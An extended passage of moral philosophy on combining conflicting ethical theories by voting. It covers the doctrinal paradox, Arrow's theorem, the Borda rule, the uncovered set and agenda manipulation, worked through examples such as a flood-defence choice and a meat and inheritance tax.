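Every way of avoiding the theorem's conclusion gives up one of its requirements. Someone choosing a method will want to know whether it can overturn a unanimous verdict.

| Method | How it works | Can it overturn a unanimous verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | vote on the reasons and deduce the verdict | yes |
| Verdict-based voting | vote on the verdict and leave the reasons open | no |
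| Sequential priority | vote in a fixed order, skipping whatever earlier results settle | yes, unless the verdict comes first |
| Distance-based merging | choose the consistent set of judgments closest to the theories' own | yes |
| Ranked agenda | accept propositions in order of support, skipping any that would cause a contradiction | no |
| High supermajority | accept only propositions with very strong support | no, but it may leave the verdict open |

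Another possibility is to give up universal domain. Majority voting is safe when the voters can be lined up from left to right so that, on each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands to one side of everyone who rejects it. The result is then the middle voter's set of judgments. List and Pettit suggest that groups might reach such an ordering through discussion. But discussion can't change a theory's judgments, and the three theories in the coercion case can't be lined up this way. Whichever one is in the middle disagrees with both of the others on one of the questions.

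A person can also give up anonymity and follow her favourite theory whenever the majorities contradict one another. This never overturns a unanimous verdict, because a verdict that every theory accepts is supported by both a majority and the favourite theory. But whenever she has to fall back on her favourite theory, the method has the same faults as My Favourite Theory.

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity because it treats the reasons differently from the verdict. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) points out that it violates most of the standard conditions, including unanimity. Someone also has to decide which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit require the premises to be logically independent but find no other neutral way to pick them. In the coercion case, any two of the three propositions could serve as the premises if the connecting rule is a substantive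 moral principle rather than a conditional that counts as true whenever its "if" part is false.

| Premises put to the vote | Results | What follows | Theory with these judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| "coercion" and "if coercion, then wrong" | yes, yes | it is wrong | T2 |
| "coercion" and "wrong" | yes, no | coercion is not always wrong | T1 |
| "if coercion, then wrong" and "wrong" | yes, no | it is not coercion | T3 |

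Choosing the premises here amounts to choosing a theory, and a person who is unsure which theory is true has no obvious basis for that choice.

Verdict-based voting avoids this problem but leaves the reasons undecided. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) grants that this may be enough in law but calls it unacceptable as a general method. The loss seems bearable for a single decision, because the hospital can still give a good explanation by saying that the release is wrong on every theory it considered, for a different reason on each. But that explanation gives less guidance for the next case than an agreed reason would, and separate votes on several related verdicts can also contradict one another.

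Sequential priority suits groups that make decisions one at a time. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier votes constrain the September decision, whatever its members now think. If the hospital votes on its three conditions first, this method permits the release. If the hospital votes on the verdict first, the method forbids the release, and the hospital has to reject whichever condition it considers last.

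Distance-based merging is a way to find a compromise between theories. In its most common form, the median rule, a person takes each consistent set of judgments, counts the answers that differ from each theory's, weights each count by their credence in that theory, and adds up the results. They then adopt the set with the smallest total. In the hospital case with three conditions, the set that permits the release differs from every theory on one condition and the verdict, so its total is 2. T1's own judgments differ from T2's and T3's on two answers each, so their total is 2 × 0.60 = 1.2. No other set has a smaller total, so the release stays forbidden.

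But this depends on how finely the question is divided into propositions. Suppose the hospital replaces each condition with six statements that are either all true or all false, perhaps the findings on a detailed form. The permissive set now differs from each theory on six findings and the verdict, for a total of 7. T1's judgments differ from T2's on twelve findings and from T3's on twelve, for a total of 12 × 0.60 = 7.2. The permissive set now has the lowest total, so the median rule permits what every theory forbids, even though no one's views have changed.

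Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues (2015), in *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties*, survey such rules and find that many, including the median rule, can overturn a unanimous judgment. One of their simplest counterexamples uses a rule that minimises the largest distance to any single voter. One voter accepts four propositions and another rejects all four, so both accept a fifth, which states that the four are all true or all false. The rule accepts two of the four and must therefore reject the fifth, the only proposition on which the voters agree. This outcome differs from each voter's judgments on three propositions, whereas the two voters' judgments differ from each other on four.

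The ranked agenda rule preserves unanimity, as Lang and colleagues prove. It accepts unanimous judgments first, and these can't contradict one another, since every voter holds them all and every voter is consistent. In the hospital case the rule accepts "not permissible" (1.00), then "fairly shared" (0.75), then "violates no right" (0.65). It must then reject "does not make things worse", despite its support of 0.60. So the hospital forbids the release on the ground that it makes things worse, a claim in which it has only 0.40 credence. The unanimous verdict is secure, but the official reason is whichever condition remains after the other two are accepted, so a modest shift in credences could change it.

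A supermajority rule can leave the reasons undecided. List showed that its results are always consistent if acceptance requires support above (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one. The hospital case has three conditions and a verdict, so k is 4 and the threshold is 0.75. Only "not permissible" exceeds it. In the coercion case the threshold is two thirds, and the rule yields the conclusion that this is coercion but no conclusion about whether it is wrong, so someone who has to act would need another method to decide that.

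### Which vote is more likely to be right

The case for premise-based voting is stronger when there is a correct answer that voters can get wrong. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz model a university department voting on tenure, which a candidate deserves if and only if she is good enough at both teaching and research. Each voter has the same chance, above one half, of judging each qualification correctly, and voters err independently. By Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more reliable on each question than a single voter and becomes almost infallible as the number of voters grows.

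If the goal is to be right for the right reasons, premise-based voting is always better in this model. It needs a majority that is right about teaching and a majority that is right about research, which can consist of different people, whereas verdict-based voting needs a single majority whose members are each right about both. With three voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time on each question, the probability of being right for the right reasons is 0.42 under premise-based voting and 0.30 under verdict-based voting. Bovens and Rabinowicz state the same general result in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions* (2006).

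If only the verdict matters, the two methods are closer in accuracy. A voter who mistakes a good teacher with weak research for a bad teacher with strong research still votes correctly against tenure, and voting on the verdict benefits more from such lucky errors. If each qualification is as likely to be present as absent, the same three voters reach the right verdict 73 per cent of the time by voting on the verdict and 71 per cent of the time by voting on the reasons. When each voter is right 80 per cent of the time, voting on the reasons does slightly better, at 90 per cent to 89. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that voting on the reasons usually does better, but that voting on the verdict tends to do better with few voters, low competence and demanding standards.

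With witnesses like these, overturning even a unanimous verdict can be correct. Suppose a candidate must meet three independent conditions, and three referees, each right 80 per cent of the time, assess her on all of them. Each referee rejects her on a different condition. On each condition, one of the two votes in favour cancels the vote against, so if the odds were even beforehand, the remaining vote makes the condition 80 per cent likely to hold. The probability that all three hold is 0.8³, or about 0.51, so the candidate is slightly more likely than not to qualify, although every referee voted against her.

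Unlike the referees' judgments, a theory's judgments are linked, because if the theory is true, all of them are true. If T1 is true, then the release violates no right, shares its burdens fairly and makes things worse. If one of the three theories is true, the probability that the release meets every condition is zero, even though each condition on its own has a probability of at least 0.60. Premise-based voting ignores this connection. The argument from reliable witnesses therefore doesn't support premise-based voting when a single person is unsure which theory is true, and verdict-based voting seems the better default in that case.

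The person may, however, suspect that the true view is a mixture of the theories, with each right about some conditions and wrong about others. Some such mixtures would permit the release, so she should add one of these as a fourth theory. If she gives it a credence of 0.10, her credence that the release is permissible rises from 0 to 0.10. If she used premise-based voting, she would act as if she were already convinced of the mixture.

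List and Pettit distinguish judgments, which are all or nothing, from credences, which come in degrees. In the two-condition case, a person can consistently have a credence of 0.65 that the release violates no right, 0.60 that it does not make things worse, and 0.25 that it is permissible. A contradiction arises only when she turns these credences into judgments, for instance by accepting as true everything she considers more likely than not.

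Institutions often have to commit themselves to reasons. Philip Pettit favours putting the reasons first when a group imposes a decision on its members, because they should be able to contest the grounds for it. An ethics committee might adopt premise-based voting for that purpose, but it would be strange to keep to it when every theory forbids the result. *The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager 1993) recommends that courts choose the method case by case, through a "metavote" held after the judges have discussed such things as whether the outcome or the reasoning matters more. If each theory's vote in a metavote depended only on the result each method would give, the metavote would add nothing, because the verdict with more credence behind it would always win.

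All these methods take the credences as given. In *Dealing with Moral Uncertainty*, Gaertner (2021) proposes a two-step procedure for examining the theories themselves, as an alternative to My Favourite Theory and to maximising expected choiceworthiness. A person rates each theory on a list of fundamental structural properties, using a common scale of qualitative verdicts, and then combines the ratings to see how far each theory satisfies the list. An outside observer can use these comparisons to see more clearly why people give the theories different credences. The procedure could help a person who can't explain why she gives T1 a credence of 0.40 and not 0.20. If she then voted with the resulting credences, the doctrinal paradox could still arise, since any three credences below one half allow it.

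## Choosing among three or more options by majority

Majority voting can produce contradictory verdicts even when nobody votes on reasons. Ranking three options requires a verdict on each of the three pairs, and a different majority can decide each one.

Suppose a river regularly floods a town, and the mayor has three plans. Plan A diverts the water onto a farm against the farmer's will and pays him the full value of his land. Plan B uses money already in the budget to build a small wall around the town centre, but a few outlying houses would still flood. Plan C protects every house with a very expensive wall, paid for by a special tax.

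Utilitarianism (T1) ranks A first because A does the most good for its cost, and C last because the money would do far more good elsewhere. The rights-based theory (T2) ranks B first because B takes nothing from anyone, then C over A because a tax intrudes less than seizing land. The contractualist theory (T3) ranks C first because nobody bears a heavy burden under it. It ranks A second because the farmer is at least compensated, and B last because a few households lose their homes to save everyone else money.

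| | T1 (0.40) | T2 (0.35) | T3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

A beats B with 0.65 of the credence (T1 and T3), B beats C with 0.75 (T1 and T2), and C beats A with 0.60 (T2 and T3). This is a majority cycle (or Condorcet cycle). Each theory's ranking is coherent, but no coherent ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A. As in the coercion case, no theory belongs to all three majorities.

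The mayor's credences are consistent, as the hospital's records were. The contradiction appears only when she treats "probably better" as if it meant "more appropriate", because plans can form a circle in which each is probably better than the next, and a rational person's preferences don't run in a circle. Whichever plan she picks, she thinks some other plan is probably better. If she votes on the plans two at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner.

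Newberry and Ord describe the same pattern with three theories, each given a credence of one third, and call it a major theoretical defect of the moral parliament. My Favourite Option has the same defect. If the theories permit only the best available option, A is 65 per cent likely to be permissible in a choice between A and B, B is 75 per cent likely in a choice between B and C, and C is 60 per cent likely in a choice between C and A.

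Newberry and Ord also think that this defect is almost unavoidable for a method that avoids fanaticism, which means letting a theory with very little credence settle a decision because the stakes are enormous on that theory. They rely on an argument by Nick Beckstead about uncertainty over facts, which concludes that every approach is too reckless, too timid, or liable to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A across different choices. Expected choiceworthiness never cycles, because it gives each option a single total, but it requires scores that are comparable across theories, and the mayor has only rankings.

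### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning several rankings into one can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces a ranking for every possible combination of the theories' rankings.
- Unanimity: if every theory ranks X above Y, so does the result.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result on X and Y depends only on how each theory ranks X against Y.
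- Non-dictatorship: no theory's ranking prevails whatever the other theories' rankings are.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) restates the last three conditions with theories as voters, but defines independence differently. Under its version, if a rule picks A over B, adding another option should not make the rule pick B instead. Arrow's version keeps the options fixed and changes the rankings.

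The flood case contains the main step of a proof. If a rule meets the first three conditions and follows T1 and T2 whenever they agree, it must rank B above C, as they both do. It must also compare A with C. If it puts A above C, it follows T1 against both other theories. If it doesn't, then C is at least level with A, so B, which is above C, must also be above A, and the rule follows T2 against both other theories. By independence, the rule must settle that pair the same way however the theories rank the remaining option, and a further argument extends this to every pair, which makes one theory a dictator. The same reasoning applies to any larger group of theories whose agreement settles the result. Unanimity guarantees that the set of all the theories is such a group, and repeating the argument shrinks it to a single theory.

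Giving the theories unequal credences doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof doesn't require equal votes. Pairwise majority voting meets the conditions of unanimity, independence and non-dictatorship, but it fails to produce a ranking when the majority preferences form a cycle. The mayor has to decide which condition to give up.

### The Borda rule

The Borda rule violates independence. An option gets one point from a theory for every option the theory ranks below it. The mayor weights each theory's points by the credence in that theory and adds them up.

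| | T1 (0.40) | T2 (0.35) | T3 (0.25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.05 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |

B wins. With three options and no ties, an option's total is 1 plus its probability of being the best minus its probability of being the worst. B is slightly less likely than A to be the best plan (0.35 against 0.40) but much less likely to be the worst (0.25 against 0.35).

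Now suppose that the expensive wall, C, turns out to be impossible to build. Only A and B remain, and A beats B by 0.65 to 0.35. The mayor was going to choose B, but she now chooses A because C, the option in last place, is unavailable. No theory's ranking of A and B has changed. This violates a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call Contraction Consistency, and they list the violation as one of two objections that defenders of the Borda rule have to answer.

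The Simpson–Kramer method also breaks the cycle, by picking the option whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is 0.60 to 0.40, B's is 0.65 to 0.35, and C's is 0.75 to 0.25, so A wins. In a cycle of this shape, the method always picks the option ranked first by the theory with the most credence, as My Favourite Theory does.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a similar cycle, in which a manager chooses between three job applicants and has credences of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 in three views. They argue that the three rankings are "rotated" versions of one another, so the ranking with the highest credence should win. The Borda rule gives the same result in their case. The rankings in the flood case are rotated in the same way, and T1's ranking has the highest credence, so by the same argument A should win. But the Borda rule picks B, and it ranks B above A whenever the credence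 in T2 is above one third. So either the argument from rotation is unsound or the Borda rule gives the wrong answer in the flood case.

### When a theory gains credence and loses the vote

The main argument for the Borda rule concerns changes in credence. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) calls a theory merely ordinal if it ranks options without scoring them. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when all the theories are merely ordinal, only the rankings and the credences should matter. From this they infer Updating Consistency, the principle that if a theory ranks X above Y, and X is already more appropriate than Y, then raising the credence in that theory and lowering the others in proportion must not reverse the result.

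MacAskill and colleagues use it against Condorcet methods, which pick the option that beats every other in pairwise votes, whenever there is one. They describe such methods, which include the Simpson–Kramer method, as the gold standard in voting theory. In their counterexample, a military commander has to take aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction, bomb an ammunition factory, go in moderately armed without striking first, or arm her soldiers heavily. A new argument then raises her credence in the strictest of her five theories from 1/16 to 5/20.

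| Theory | Before | After | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | hospital, factory, no strike, heavy arms |
| Partial consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, factory, no strike |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | heavy arms, hospital, no strike, factory |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | factory, no strike, heavy arms, hospital |
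| Strict non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | no strike, heavy arms, factory, hospital |

Before the strict theory gains credence, the Simpson–Kramer method picks heavy arms, whose worst defeat is 10 to 6 against no strike. Afterwards, that defeat grows to 14 to 6, while the factory's worst defeat is only 11 to 9, so the method picks the factory. The verdict has moved from the strict theory's second choice to its third. Under the Borda rule, the same change moves the verdict from bombing the hospital, which the strict theory ranks last, to heavy arms. Extra credence in a theory can't move the Borda verdict to an option that theory ranks lower, because it only adds more of that theory's own points.

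Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every Condorcet method that picks a single winner, not just the Simpson–Kramer method, can fail in this way. But his proof needs at least four options. With three, the Simpson–Kramer method never fails in this way, because giving a theory more credence can't worsen an option's biggest defeat by more than it worsens the biggest defeat of an option the theory ranks lower. So this objection gives the mayor no direct reason to prefer B to A. It matters to her only if she wants to use the same rule when there are more options.

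My Favourite Option also satisfies Updating Consistency, so that condition doesn't single out the Borda rule either. MacAskill and colleagues reject My Favourite Option because it ignores everything below first place. To single out Borda, they add Cancellation, which holds that if each option is as likely to be better than any given rival as to be worse, all the options are equally appropriate. Peyton Young proved that Borda is the only rule awarding points by position that satisfies Cancellation.

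Suppose a person has 0.5 credence in a theory that ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, and 0.5 in one that ranks them C, B, A. Cancellation implies a three-way tie, but she may doubt this because B can't be the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues reply that preferring B is a kind of risk aversion. They treat risk neutrality as the default when theories give scores, and think it should be the default for rankings too. This reply is weak because risk neutrality means counting a gain and a loss of the same size equally, and rankings contain no sizes.

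### Hidden scores and duplicate options

With three options, the Borda rule treats the step from last place to the middle as equal to the step from the middle to first. Tarsney objects to the rule as a whole, arguing that this spacing is arbitrary unless scores underlie the rankings, and a merely ordinal theory has no such scores.

In the flood case, the verdict depends on the spacing. Suppose the best plan on each theory gets 1 point, the worst gets 0, and the middle one gets s, a number between 0 and 1. A then has 0.40 + 0.25s in total and B has 0.35 + 0.40s. B leads if s is more than 1/3, and A leads if it is less. The Borda rule in effect sets s at 1/2, although the three theories give no reason to prefer 1/2 to 1/4.

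One can also calculate Borda scores without giving any points for position, by adding each option's winning margins in the pairwise votes and subtracting its losing margins. A beats B by 0.30 and loses to C by 0.20, for a net score of 0.10. B's score is 0.20 and C's is −0.30. These scores come from differences in credence, so they don't require assuming hidden scores. *Impartial Ordinalism* (Nehring 2023) likewise treats combining rankings as a problem of rational choice in its own right, and one application is to moral theories that may be "intrinsically ordinal".

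But adding up margins counts every rival option equally, so the result depends on how many rivals there are. Tarsney's other objection is that the Borda rule is sensitive to how a person divides up her options. The mayor could pay the farmer by cheque or by bank transfer, and every theory is indifferent between the two. If she lists these as separate options, B loses.

| | One version of A | Two versions of A | Two versions of A, each counted as half |
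|---|---|---|---|
| A (each version) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.30 |

B loses ground because it now suffers two defeats by A instead of one.

The last column shows the effect of MacAskill's proposed remedy, which puts a measure on the options so that splitting one option into two divides its weight between them. This works for exact duplicates, but less well when one version is slightly worse. Suppose the mayor could also pay the farmer a month late, which every theory ranks just below paying him on time. If m is the share of plan A's weight that she gives to late payment, A's score with prompt payment rises to 0.10 + m, because it now has another option to beat. B stays at 0.20. Once m is above 0.10, A with prompt payment outscores B, so adding the option to pay late changes which flood plan wins.

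Tarsney doubts there is any natural way to choose such a measure without making the verdict depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. The objection seems right here, since it is hard to see why late payment should count as 5 per cent of the plan rather than 15.

### The uncovered set

Tarsney's alternative uses only the results of pairwise votes, ignoring the margins. It is called the McKelvey uncovered set, and a person can find it as follows:

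1. Compare every pair of options, weighting the theories by credence, and record which option wins or whether they tie.
2. Say that X covers Y if X beats Y, X also beats everything that Y beats, and everything that beats X also beats Y.
3. Remove every option that some other option covers. Any option that remains is appropriate.

In the flood case, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A doesn't cover B, because B beats C and A does not. For the same reason, B doesn't cover C, and C doesn't cover A. All three plans remain, so the mayor may choose any of them.

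The three plans are exactly alike in their pairwise results, so this can be an accurate answer even though it may look like a failure to answer the question. An option that beat all the others, as the retrial did for the judge Julia, would cover them all and be the only one left.

The uncovered set never contains a dominated option. If every theory ranks X above Y, then X beats Y. X also beats every option that Y beats, because any theory that ranks Y above a third option ranks X above it too. X therefore covers Y. The late payment to the farmer is excluded for this reason and has no effect on the other plans. Listing cheque and bank transfer separately doesn't affect B or C either. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) reports the same general result, and adds that the uncovered set always lies inside the top cycle, the smallest group of options whose members all beat everything outside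 it.

The uncovered set also does better than the Simpson–Kramer method in the commander's case. Before her credences change, it contains the hospital, the factory and heavy arms. Afterwards it contains the hospital, no strike and heavy arms. No strike, the strict theory's favourite, has replaced the factory, its third choice, which is an improvement according to that theory. Tarsney claims only that his rule mostly avoids the objection from changing credences, and it does so partly because it leaves more of the decision open.

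How far the uncovered set narrows the choice depends on the options. *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments* (2018) studies random contests in which chance decides each pairwise result independently. As the number of options grows, the uncovered set almost always keeps all of them, even if many of the contests are heavily biased. With a thousand options, the condition for this result allows an option's chance of winning a contest to range from about 0.12 to 0.88. Moulin showed that the uncovered set is the most selective rule that satisfies three axioms, so any rule that narrows the choice further must violate at least one of them. The axioms require the rule to pick an option that beats all the others and to treat options alike regardless of their names. They also require that if the rule picks an option from each of two overlapping lists, it still picks that option when the lists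 are merged.

A few ethical theories ranking real options will not resemble a thousand random contests, because a theory that ranks one way of seizing land low usually ranks the others low too. *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* finds much smaller uncovered sets when the options are ways of assigning items to people, with only two options left in many of the simulated cases. Assigning items is also a special setting, and neither result shows how often the rule would settle a moral question.

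### Choosing between the two rules

The two sides disagree less than it may seem, since MacAskill and colleagues admit that Condorcet methods are appealing. They imagine a tennis tournament in which one player beats everyone, but always in a final-set tiebreak, while another narrowly loses to her and beats everyone else in straight sets. They don't find it obvious whether to favour the unbeaten player, as a Condorcet method does, or the other, as the Borda rule does.

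They also don't recommend the Borda rule when theories supply scores. If A, B and C score 10, 9 and 0 on one theory and 0, 90 and 100 on another, with equal credence in each, the Borda rule produces a three-way tie because it ignores how close B comes to the best score on both. Tarsney goes further and argues that no single rule suits every set of theories, because the right way to combine them depends on their claims and the reasons for those claims.

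Both rules may also have to handle theories that do not rank every pair of options. Suppose that, under T2, a tax and an unprotected house are wrongs of such different kinds that B and C are incomparable. T2 would then lack the complete ranking that Borda points require. MacAskill and colleagues set such theories aside when they defend the Borda rule. Pairwise voting does not require a complete ranking, because T2's weight can be left out of the vote between B and C. B would still beat C, by 0.40 to 0.25, and the uncovered set would still contain all three plans.

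Someone who needs a single answer could find the uncovered set and then use the Borda rule to choose from it. In the flood case this selects B, with or without the option of paying late. But the combined rule is a Condorcet method, so with four or more options it can violate Updating Consistency, and satisfying that condition was the main reason for using Borda.

A more modest repair is to remove only the dominated options, merge any options that every theory ranks equally, and apply the Borda rule to the rest. Removing and merging don't depend on how much credence a theory has, as long as it has some, so the repaired rule still satisfies Updating Consistency. The repair handles late payment and the choice between cheque and bank transfer, but not variants that the theories rank differently. If the mayor could pay the farmer a pension instead of a lump sum, and T2 slightly preferred the pension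 while T1 and T3 slightly preferred the lump sum, neither version would be dominated. The lump-sum version of A would then get 1.70 points and B 1.45, so A would win again.

The mayor should check whether her verdict depends on such details by running the Borda rule again after removing each losing option in turn, and again after splitting or merging similar options. If the same plan keeps winning, she can choose it with some confidence. If the winner changes, as it does here, the rankings and credences don't settle the matter, and she needs to know how much better one plan is than another according to each theory.

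## The order of votes and the choice of options to vote on

When majorities form a cycle, the order of the pairwise votes decides the winner, and some orders can even select a dominated option.

Suppose the mayor of the flooded town has a fourth plan. The first three are diverting the river (w), building the small wall (x) and building the large wall (y). The fourth (z) is to have the same large wall built by a contractor who charges more and finishes a year later. All three theories rank z just below y.

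| | T1 (0.40) | T2 (0.35) | T3 (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | w | x | y |
| Second | x | y | z |
| Third | y | z | w |
| Worst | z | w | x |

The mayor puts x against y, then the winner against w, then that winner against z.

| Vote | Winner | Credence behind the winner |
|---|---|---|
| x against y | x | 0.75 (T1 and T2) |
| x against w | w | 0.65 (T1 and T3) |
| w against z | z | 0.60 (T2 and T3) |

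She hires z, the slower and more expensive contractor, although every theory ranks y above z. Each vote reflects the credences correctly, but y loses the first vote and is never compared with z.

Four options can be voted on in twelve different orders, since it makes no difference which of the first two the mayor names first. Plan x wins in five of these orders, w and y win in three each, and z, the dominated plan, wins only in the order above.

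In *Complexities of Majority Voting*, Miller (2015) calls this kind of procedure an amendment agenda and says that Anglo-American legislatures generally use it. Continental European parliaments more often use a successive agenda, in which members vote yes or no on one option at a time until one gets a majority. Switching to a successive agenda would not protect the mayor. Suppose delegates vote yes only on an option they prefer to every option still to come, and the order is y, x, w, z. Then y gets 0.25, x gets 0.35 and w gets 0.40. None of these is a majority, so z is chosen.

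The uncovered set excludes every dominated option, including z. Plan y covers z because y beats both z and w, the only plan that z beats. The only plan that beats y is x, which also beats z. Nothing covers w, x or y, so the mayor may choose any of them. She could also remove dominated options before the first vote, which would eliminate z too, but then whichever of w, x and y entered the voting last would win.

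### McKelvey's theorem

Many moral choices concern amounts, such as how much to give or how heavily to tax something. The options then form a continuous space, where an agenda can do far more damage. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved the central result. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out what it assumes:

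- The options are points in a space of two or more dimensions.
- Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it.
- No option is unbeaten, so for every option there is another that a majority prefers.
- Voters choose sincerely between the two options in front of them, without thinking about later votes.
- One person, the agenda setter, knows everyone's preferences and can propose as many options as she likes, in any order.

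Under these assumptions, a chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other. The agenda setter can therefore reach an option that every voter thinks is worse than the starting option.

The theorem needs at least two dimensions. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains that majorities can't cycle along a single line if each voter likes options less the further they lie from her ideal point in either direction. With an odd number of voters, the middle voter's ideal point then beats every other option. In two dimensions, a median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, and an option is unbeaten only if every median line passes through it. This almost never happens with equal votes. Unequal credences allow a more ordinary exception, because no option can beat the ideal point of a theory with more than half the credence.

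### Thirty votes to a 175 per cent tax

Suppose a legislator is unsure how heavily to tax meat and inheritances. T1 favours 20 per cent on both. T2 favours 30 per cent on meat and 20 on inheritances, and T3 favours 25 per cent on meat and about 29 on inheritances. If ten percentage points count as one unit of distance, the three ideal points are the corners of an equilateral triangle of side 1. Any two theories together still have a majority.

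The current taxes lie at the centre of the triangle, equally far from all three ideals. The agenda setter first reflects them across the side that joins T1's ideal to T3's. Both ideals lie on that side, so each is equally far from the current taxes and their reflection, and T1 and T3 are indifferent between the two. If she moves the reflection very slightly back towards the side, it becomes closer to both ideals than the current taxes are, and it wins by 0.65 to 0.35. She then reflects the winner across the side between T1 and T2, and the next winner across the side between T2 and T3. The table leaves out the tiny adjustments.

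| | Meat tax | Inheritance tax | Distance from T1's ideal | Distance from T2's ideal | Distance from T3's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25% | 23% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| T1 and T3 approve | 20% | 26% | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| T1 and T2 approve | 20% | 14% | 0.58 | 1.15 | 1.53 |
| T2 and T3 approve | 40% | 26% | 2.08 | 1.15 | 1.53 |

After three votes, the result is worse than the starting point according to every theory. On each theory, two of the votes make things slightly better and the other makes them much worse. A majority vote counts only which option each theory ranks higher, not by how much, so the large losses don't prevent any of the three changes from winning.

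One round of three reflections moves any option 1.5 units along a fixed axis, here towards a higher meat tax, and flips it to the other side of that axis. The next round moves it another 1.5 units and undoes the flip. Ten rounds, or thirty votes, therefore raise the meat tax by 150 percentage points, to 175 per cent, and return the inheritance tax to 23 per cent. The adjustments that win each vote barely affect this, because reflections preserve distances and so don't magnify earlier adjustments. Thirty shifts of 0.001 units change the result by at most 0.03 units.

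The proposals swing more widely as the chain approaches this result. In the tenth round, the agenda setter proposes a 45 per cent subsidy on meat with a 144 per cent inheritance tax. She then replaces the inheritance tax with a subsidy of 104 per cent before proposing the final pair of taxes. Few legislators would consider an inheritance tax above 100 per cent, so ordinary limits on the options would block this particular chain.

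Feld and colleagues show that chains that move outward quickly typically make wide swings, and they derive limits on the speed using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. If the yolk's radius is r, one vote can move the outcome at most 2r further from the yolk's centre. The triangle's yolk is the largest circle that fits inside it, with r about 0.29, so a chain would need at least 26 votes to get 15 units from the centre. Moving towards the centre is much easier, and an agenda setter can always reach an option closer to the centre than the present one in at most two votes.

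Limiting how far each proposal may differ from the last also slows outward movement. Feld and colleagues give an example where r is 1 and no step may exceed 6. They calculate that in one vote, an outcome 10 units from the centre can move outward by less than a third of the usual maximum, and an outcome 30 units from the centre by only a tenth.

### Whether ethical theories fit the theorem

Ethical theories rarely have ideal points with preferences that weaken evenly in every direction. A utilitarian would judge the two taxes by their effects on well-being, and a small rise in one might matter more than a large rise in the other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) extended the result to much more general preferences, so uneven preferences alone do not avoid the problem.

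Prohibitions can make a bigger difference. Suppose T2 and T3 both count any tax above 100 per cent as confiscation, and rank every option that includes one below every option that doesn't. Together they have 0.60 of the credence, so no majority can favour a forbidden option over a permitted one, and the chain of votes can't reach a meat tax of 175 per cent. If only T2 ranked the options this way, the other two theories could outvote it.

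How closely the theories agree also matters. *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences* (Feld and Grofman 1990) models a person who has several ideal points and chooses by an internal majority vote among them. Her preferences can cycle, but only among options at roughly similar distances from a centre. She always prefers an option to any other that is more than 2r further from the centre, where r is the radius of a circle that plays the same role as the yolk. Feld and Grofman expect this circle to be small for most people. That seems reasonable for someone choosing between similar versions of one theory, but less so for someone torn between utilitarianism and a theory of rights.

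Their result also suggests a simple test for a long chain of votes: a direct vote between the starting point and the end point. In the tax case, any end point more than 0.58 units from the centre loses to the starting point, even if a majority approved every step between them.

A morally uncertain person usually has no opponent setting her agenda. She might still drift by changing her policy whenever most of her credence favours a change. But moving towards the centre is much easier than moving away from it, so accidental drift is unlikely to take her very far, and a result like the 175 per cent tax almost requires someone to plan it.

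### Delegates who look ahead

So far the delegates have considered only the vote in front of them. If they know the whole agenda, they can work backwards from the last vote, and z no longer wins under the mayor's agenda. When x meets w in the second vote, T1's delegates favour w but know it would then lose to z, which they rank last. They therefore vote for x, which goes on to beat z. The first vote is in effect a choice between x and y as final results, so x wins again.

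Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved a general limit of this kind in 1984. If the agenda setter has to announce a fixed agenda in advance and the voters look ahead, she can't obtain any option that the status quo covers. Feld and colleagues show that, in a space of options, this means the outcome can't be more than 4r further from the centre than the status quo is. For taxes that start at the centre of the triangle, the limit is about 1.15 units, however long the agenda is.

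A simpler safeguard is to put the status quo in the final vote, as Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally requires. The winner is then either the status quo or an option that beats it, even if the delegates don't look ahead. This keeps the taxes within 0.58 units of the centre. But a dominated status quo can still survive. If the town had already signed with the slower contractor, z would be the status quo, and the agenda that selects z already puts it last.

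Looking ahead also gives much less protection if the agenda setter can choose each proposal after seeing the previous result. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies this case with four options, and its three-voter example has the same rankings as the flood case under different labels. Suppose y is the plan in force, and an official with a stake in the slower firm ranks the plans z, w, x, y. In each of three rounds, he proposes the plan he likes best among those that a majority prefers to the one in force.

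| Round | Plan in force | Proposal | Final result if it passes | Final result if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y | x | z | w |
| 2 | x | w | z | w |
| 3 | w | z | z | w |

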